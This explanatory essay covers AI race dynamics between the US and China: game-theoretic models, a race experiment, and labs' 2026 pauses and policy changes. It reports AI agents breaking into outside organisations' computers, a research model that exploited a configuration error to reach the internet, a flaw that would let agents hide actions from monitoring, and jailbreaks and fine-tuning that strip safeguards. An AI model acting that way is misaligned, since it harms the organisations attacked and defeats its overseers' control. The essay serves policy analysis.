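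The leader's safety level depends on the ratio of its lead to enmity, so a policy that widens the lead won't make the leader choose more safety if it raises enmity by the same proportion. For example, if the lead rose from 0.3 to 0.45 and enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader would still choose a safety level of 0.5. American chip controls may well increase both, since they hold back Chinese labs and Beijing regards them as hostile. If they raise enmity by a larger proportion than the lead, they make the race more dangerous. Nobody has measured either effect on the model's scale, so the model can't show whether the controls have made AI development safer.

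The derivation uses only the follower's enmity. American hostility towards China matters here mainly because of the hostility it provokes in Beijing.

When a leader has several followers, only the one with the smallest ratio of distance behind (D) to enmity (e) affects its choice. For example, an American competitor that is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2 puts the same pressure on the leader as a Chinese lab that is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.6, because both ratios are 0.5. If the American competitor moves any closer, the Chinese lab no longer affects the leader's choice. This may often be the case in practice, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are usually much closer to each other than any Chinese lab is to the best of them.

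### How much a small lead decides

The highest score always wins in the original model. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

Here exp is the exponential function, and m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how much a lead affects the chance of winning. A team that is 0.3 ahead wins 57 percent of the time if m is 1, 82 percent if m is 5 and 95 percent if m is 10. In a less decisive race, luck matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners, so the race is usually safer. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

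Luck also changes the effect of information. In one example with high enmity, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own, as long as m, the decisiveness of the race, is below about 6. States that learn they are far behind stop competing, and in a less decisive race this outweighs the danger of close rivals learning that they are close.

A mistaken belief about a rival can be enough to drive a race, as it was with long-range missiles in the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it is weak evidence that the model is right in general.

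Their model also covers races in which both the winner and the loser can cause a disaster. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each controls only part of the total risk. This version seems closer to AI than the original, since a lab in second place can also release a dangerous model.

### The frustrated follower

In the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a different conclusion about close races. In their model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period they can wait, deploy the most powerful version they can build, or deploy a weaker version they understand better. A follower far behind has little chance of winning, so it waits. But a hostile follower only somewhat behind may deploy early, because that is its best chance of winning. If it catches up, it becomes more careful, since it can now get the same performance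 more safely.

A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. If this is right, widening the American lead could make the race more dangerous at first, and safer only once Chinese labs had little chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues consider a case in which the United States and China grow more hostile and one of them leads in autonomous weapons. Other countries might reduce the danger by helping the follower catch up or helping the leader get further ahead, but the researchers think reducing the hostility may be better.

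The two models differ because, when everyone's capability is known, the follower in Armstrong's model never wins, so all the danger comes from a leader trying to stay ahead. Which model fits better depends on whether a lab a few months behind could gain a decisive advantage by deploying early. That seems doubtful for a general AI system, since the leader could soon release a better one, but more plausible for a weapon.

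Stafford and colleagues also show how safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful version has more than a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. That risk makes both states wait while one is ahead. If researchers reduce the risk to 16 percent, both states deploy it at every stage, and the total risk can rise. This is less likely between bitter enemies, who may deploy the dangerous version anyway and so benefit from any improvement in its safety.

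### When competitors can slow down

The competitors in Armstrong's model choose a safety level once, but real developers can watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster only while the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of that research. In one outcome, equally advanced firms pause if they are slightly ahead of safety research but keep racing if they are far ahead. Part of the reason is that each further advance can add less danger than the last, while the pause needed for safety research to catch up grows longer. An agreement to slow down would therefore be easier to keep if the firms made it early.

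*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the finding that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development so that safety work can keep up. A firm that can't see whether its competitor has slowed down has less reason to slow down itself. By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that information was dangerous, partly because the teams in their model had no chance to cooperate over time.

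Other models also allow for restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that two states may each have a selfish reason to accept a moratorium, depending on the gap between them, the winner's advantage and the harm a catastrophe would cause. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The pact resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power.

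### An experiment

There is little direct evidence on whether people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simplified race in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

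The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher. They found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. When the researchers explored the data further, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it.

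The second pattern fits Stafford's frustrated follower better than Armstrong's nervous leader, but the evidence for it is weak because the effect of being ahead or behind was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment didn't test how people behave when a disaster would harm everyone.

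### How well the premises hold

The first premise, that safety work slows a developer down, applies to some precautions much more than others. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the testing and disclosure rules then under discussion would add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model, and that rules likely to follow might add another 1 percent. Together, they would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8 to 1. The essay equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the loss would be three to six days. These are rough figures based partly on private conversations, but even if the true costs are several times higher, competition with China is a poor reason to skip such tests. Holding back a finished model for three months would cause a much greater delay, using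 up half of a six-month lead.

Safety can also help a product sell. A bank won't buy an AI agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email, so developers competing for its business have a reason to fix that flaw. But customers pay mainly to avoid failures that would hurt them. They have much less reason to pay to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people, which is the kind of risk the race argument is about.

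Some failures harm mainly the developer that causes them. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which only the careless side bears the risk. The other side can then wait to see whether its rival fails. This should weaken the pressure to accept risk, but doesn't remove it, because there is still a reward for winning. Stafford and colleagues found that their main results still held under this assumption. They mention that more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, while the US military was rapidly modernising its aircraft.

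The premise of a single large prize is more doubtful. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks, so a country that races ahead often speeds up its competitors. Graylin points out that the most popular model in Cursor, a programming tool, changed almost every month in 2025. If second place is worth nearly as much as first, enmity is low and a leader has less to lose by being careful. But companies would still hurry to gain a few months of extra sales, and there would again be a large prize for coming first if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly.

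Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, doubts that the two countries are in the same race. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes another of his essays, which calls the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely a fiction. He argues that almost everyone who tells the stronger versions of this story is Western, and that many of them benefit from the investment and light regulation it helps to justify. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of his co-authors, gives the example of the investor Marc Andreessen, who named Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI in an essay opposing safety regulation.

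The commercial motive is real, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Ó hÉigeartaigh's description fits the Chinese government's published plans better than it fits DeepSeek, whose founder wants to build AGI. The American missile programme shows that a race can happen even if only one side believes in it. If American developers expect a Chinese lab to overtake them, they may cut corners whether or not the lab is racing them.

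His claim that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies is better supported. In the model, a leader responds to whichever competitor puts the most pressure on it, and for a leading American lab that is often another American lab. Much of the race pressure would therefore remain even if China stopped developing AI. Pressure between American labs would also be easier to relieve, because an American law could slow all the leading ones at once without China's agreement, at least until their shared lead over Chinese labs became small.

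## What developers and governments have done under competitive pressure

Competition did not always stop AI companies from slowing down in 2026. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, partly because its competitors might not do the same, but OpenAI twice paused training of its latest models and scrapped a release after its agents broke into other organisations' computers. The companies attributed these decisions to other developers or to accidents, and rarely mentioned China. Politicians mentioned China much more often, usually to argue against limits on AI.

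### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to Firstpost, the policy required the company to pause or delay more advanced models if their abilities outpaced its safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version without that requirement. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the most significant update to the policy so far.

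Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. Tests often can't settle whether a model is dangerous, which makes it hard to persuade governments or competitors to act. Politicians had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. A company may also be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. RAND, for example, considers the security needed to keep out the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

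Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) adds the argument that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

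China does not appear in any of these explanations. Anthropic's closest competitors in February were OpenAI and Google, while the best Chinese models were about half a year behind, so the pressure probably came mainly from other American companies. This competitive pressure is hard to separate from financial pressure, because a developer that falls behind also loses customers and investors.

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model if the company has a significant lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. In the second case, Anthropic will hold its model back until its own safeguards are at least as good. A highly capable model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless competitor, where the pressure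 to weaken safeguards should be strongest. Anthropic clarified in April that it may pause in other situations too, but it doesn't have to.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors didn't make similar commitments. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post recalls more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. Both accounts can be true. The Wall Street Journal blamed competitive pressure for the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says he thinks this explanation is oversimplified but not wrong.

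Other companies had already made their safeguards depend on what their competitors did. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that it might adopt its own measures only if other developers adopted similar ones. That April OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to announce the change and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to remain more protective than the other developer. These clauses apply to any competitor, whether American or Chinese.

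### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that a leading lab will sometimes pause while its competitors continue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked.

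In late September OpenAI also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company thought the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer than planned for a new model.

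Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

These pauses contradict the strongest version of the race argument, in which competition prevents any developer from stopping. But they were short, and most followed accidents. The September pause ended within 11 days of the incident that caused it. Self-interest also explains much of the caution, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would stop to prevent a disaster before there were any warning signs.

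OpenAI resumed work before outsiders had verified all its fixes. On 22 October METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

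GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, this rating roughly means the model helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a good mid-career research engineer would. Bloomberg notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI may have released the model simply because it was ready, but if it was under pressure to hurry, the obvious sources are a domestic competitor and money.

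### The employees' letter

The best direct testimony about race pressure comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by July. The signatories, who include Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, say that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They warn that automated research could speed up AI development until nobody understands or controls the resulting systems.

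The employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for deliberate pacing. They don't yet ask anyone to slow down, and signing committed none of their employers to anything.

OpenAI has since proposed one such tool. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, the company published figures in November on how its models' perplexity had fallen during pre-training, asked other companies to do the same, and suggested using the measure to pace AI development. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text, so a lower figure is better. If companies reported it honestly, they could agree on how fast it may fall. But such a limit would miss most of the progress from post-training, which now uses far more of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute than pre-training does.

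Some employees want more power over these decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* describes the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that helps workers organise. Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, but deals between unions attract less scrutiny. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic could, for example, jointly refuse to build a model that would be harder to monitor. Joint refusal is only a proposal so far, but it directly addresses the fear that a competitor will build whatever one company turns down.

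### China as a political argument

The clearest case of a government rejecting caution because of China came in September 2026, when Trump opposed calls to slow AI development. He said that the United States had to keep its lead and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* adds that he called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

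Chinese state media were just as suspicious. Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Both sides treated a proposal for caution as a possible advantage for the other.

In January 2026 the Pentagon also required the armed forces to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, according to Enow's *The 30-Day problem*. In its AI strategy that month, the Pentagon argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. A month leaves little time to find out how a new model behaves in military work.

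Officials have sometimes used Chinese models to justify decisions they had already made. Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1, so the model can't have been the reason. A week later, after R1 had alarmed investors, his AI adviser David Sacks said the model showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

Sacks's other positions also make it doubtful that the lead over China was his main concern. Scott Alexander notes in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that Sacks opposed safety regulation while working to loosen controls on chip exports. Alexander cites an Institute for Progress calculation that one plan for chip sales would have cut America's compute advantage from 10–30x to about 2x, and he estimates that safety rules would hardly change it. Someone who mainly wanted to stay ahead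 of China would normally worry much more about the chips. The two positions are consistent only if selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology, as Jensen Huang argues, and Beijing's efforts to replace Nvidia make that doubtful.

Companies have invoked China in similar ways. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after he attended Trump's inauguration, telling the president that America must win "the AI War", according to Transformer. Scale AI sold data and services to AI developers and the US military, so it stood to gain from more spending on AI and the military.

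### The price of caution

The cost of safety work depends mostly on whether it delays a model. To estimate the cost of testing, Alexander looked at the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, another non-profit that tests models, which he put at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work. If the company's next flagship model costs $25 billion to train, the tests add 0.1 percent. He settled on about 1 percent after people at AI labs told him that complexity, staffing and delays would bring the total to that level.

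Accidents can delay developers. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra set OpenAI back by weeks to months. OpenAI also had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might have avoided these setbacks without slowing OpenAI overall. This is plausible, but he can't show how many of the setbacks more caution would have prevented.

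Safety rules may also protect the American lead. Alexander notes that the security needed to stop a hostile AI from escaping a data centre also keeps Chinese spies out. He adds that light rules now could prevent much harsher ones after a disaster.

### How much time the lead would buy

Amodei (2026) goes much further than testing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI has begun to speed up its own development. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

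Anthropic has committed only to the first step, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Outside evaluators could check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but their presence alone doesn't slow its work.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. But he believes democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China. Chinese models are four to eight months behind, so the lead is too short. Gaining the extra time would require the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes tighter controls could bring, an agreement with Beijing, or Chinese labs that slow down when American ones do.

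The effect of an American slowdown is easy to work out if the lag is measured in months of progress at the normal American pace:

new lag = old lag − American progress lost × (1 − share of the slowdown that Chinese labs share)

American labs lose six months of progress if they stop for six months or work at half speed for a year. The result depends heavily on how much Chinese labs slow down too:

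| How much of the slowdown Chinese labs share | A lag of 4 months becomes | A lag of 8 months becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | China leads by 2 months | 2 months |
| Half | 1 month | 5 months |
| All | 4 months | 8 months |

This calculation assumes that all the leading American labs slow down together. When OpenAI paused in September, Anthropic and Google kept working, so the United States lost less ground than OpenAI did.

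### Whether followers slow down too

Chinese labs learn from American models, data and methods, so they would have less to learn if American labs slowed down. Critics such as Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, say a slowdown would help China, which would be right if Chinese labs kept their present speed.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to measure this dependence. It relies on an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a 13-month lead. Distillation would then cut that lead by about half, leaving a gap close to the measured one. The estimate for distillation is rough because it rests partly on DeepSeek's R1 experiment with much smaller models.

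By these figures, Chinese labs would need between about six and a half and 13 months to catch up if American labs stopped completely. They would need the shorter time if they kept up their present speed, and the longer time if they lost every benefit of following and had to rely on their own compute. A three-month pause would therefore be fairly safe for the United States, but a year-long pause would probably use up its lead.

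Limiting compute would reduce American labs' lead less than a complete stop would. A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. If this relationship holds, American labs that gave up half their research compute would lose about three months of their lead.

Companies could also keep developing models at full speed but release each one six months later. Chinese labs would have to learn from older models, so the gap between the two countries' best models might not shrink. But the American models on sale might be no better than Chinese ones for a while. ChinaTalk expects American companies would lose some revenue, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese labs. Late release also wouldn't address the danger that prompted Amodei's essay, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

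Better defences against distillation would change these results. ChinaTalk cites early evidence from Anthropic that the company's newest defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that reduction lasts, the American lead should grow. But Chinese labs would then depend less on American progress, so each month of an American slowdown would reduce the lead by more.

Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks the measured lag of Chinese models matters less than the American advantage in compute, which he puts at nine to one. He estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as much compute as a competitor can do research about 1.9 times as fast. American labs could therefore match the speed of Chinese research with part of their compute and use the rest for safety and serving customers. Even if Chinese models caught up, the United States could run about nine times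 as many copies of American models. This is a strong argument for a limited slowdown, but it depends on export controls remaining effective and on American labs resuming full speed before a Chinese lab gets far ahead.

### When a lead is large enough

Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down, but there is no point at which that goal is met. Qian objects that even if the gap between the models grew, people in Washington would find another Chinese advantage to fear, such as electricity, data or the number of factories using AI. She sees this as a psychological problem more than a technical one, and expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

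One popular way to widen the American lead is to speed up AI development through recursive self-improvement, as some of the policies Qian describes would do. This defeats the purpose of pacing, because recursive self-improvement is the process Amodei wants to slow. A government that used automated research to gain another six months might create more danger than it could fix in that time.

Qian's evidence comes from conversations, so it doesn't prove that Washington would never accept a lead as sufficient. A government could answer her objection by stating in advance how large a lead would be enough and how it would measure that lead. For example, it might limit automated research whenever American models had led by at least six months on several independent tests for half a year. The American government had announced no such rule by early December 2026.

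### Safety practice in Chinese labs

Chinese labs have published less about severe risks than the leading American ones. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed voluntary commitments to test their models and set up safety teams. Z.ai had also promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish a framework explaining when it would consider a model too dangerous to release. By the end of 2025 neither Z.ai nor any other Chinese company had published one, although several American companies had.

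State-backed researchers have done some of this work instead. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for severe risks and tested Chinese and foreign models against it. The tests covered hacking, biological weapons, persuasion and other dangers. No model crossed the framework's "red lines", but many reached the lower "yellow lines", which call for stronger safeguards.

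The difference between the countries is smaller when the comparison includes all American companies. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, graded eight developers on safety in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, the same as Meta and xAI, and Alibaba received a D−. Companies score higher if they publish their policies, so the grades may underrate a lab that does careful work without publishing it.

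DeepSeek published safety tests with its R1 paper in Nature. The company rated the model's own safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found that a separate filter on its service improved the results considerably. But that filter runs on DeepSeek's computers, so someone who downloads R1 gets only the model, with its weaker protection.

Outside tests found that protection easy to defeat. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards in 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Researchers at Cisco had earlier got R1 to answer all 50 harmful prompts in their test. The same method worked almost as well on an American open model, Meta's largest Llama 3.1, where it succeeded 96 percent of the time. It succeeded only 26 percent of the time on OpenAI's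 o1-preview.

Competition may also shorten testing in Chinese labs. If Nathan Lambert is right that Z.ai releases models within days of finishing them, it has little time for safety tests. Z.ai's motive seems largely commercial, and it competes with half a dozen other Chinese labs, so it would have reason to hurry even without American competitors.

### Chinese rules and official warnings

The Chinese state regulates chatbots more strictly than the American federal government does. Since August 2023, companies that offer a chatbot to the public in China have generally had to pass a security assessment and register it. Under the accompanying technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable ones. Most of the risks listed in the standard concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial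 wrongdoing. The rules do little about weapons or loss of control over AI, and they don't require a lab to test a model for these dangers before publishing its weights abroad.

Chinese regulators have also relaxed rules to help their industry. Their first draft, in April 2023, required AI output to be true and accurate, which no language model can guarantee. The final rules, three months later, required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted research and services that companies don't offer to the public. They also promised state support for the industry. China was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, so the changes look like a response to race pressure, though officials may also have realised that their first draft was unworkable.

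Senior Chinese officials have nevertheless warned about AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety to a car's brakes and said that nobody can accelerate with confidence without control of the brakes. A national safety framework published that September discussed loss of control and warned that open models could pass on flaws to other products or help criminals. In an article in September 2026, Chen Yixin gave similar warnings while still treating the United States as a rival. Officials in both countries can evidently take the dangers seriously and still treat the rivalry as a reason to keep developing AI.

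Ding and Anderson reported in autumn 2026 that Chinese companies were scaling back their models' hacking abilities while the government considered its proposed export rule. If adopted, the rule could let Beijing check the most powerful models before their weights leave the country. But it is mainly an export control, so it may protect Chinese technology without making the released models safer.

### Weights that nobody can withdraw

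Once a lab releases a model's weights, it can no longer switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. If someone discovers that Kimi K3 has a dangerous ability, Moonshot can change its own service but not the copies other people hold. Labs that offer a paid service before they publish the weights have only a week or two to discover such a problem.

Users can also retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues did this to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model then refused only about 1 percent of such requests. A careful lab therefore has to test what its model could do once someone has removed its safeguards.

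OpenAI postponed the release of its open models by several weeks for further safety tests before publishing them in August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that a developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them. OpenAI's researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They concluded that the release would add little to the existing danger, partly because other open models, including Chinese ones, were already nearly as capable in biology.

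Anthropic reasoned similarly in June 2026, when it showed that Kimi K2.7 could write the exploit code that had led to Fable 5's suspension. The argument is sound for any single release, since a model adds little danger if criminals can already get an equally capable one. But if every developer uses this argument, each release makes the next easier to justify, and the total danger grows. Chinese open models can therefore weaken the case for American safeguards even while months behind American models.
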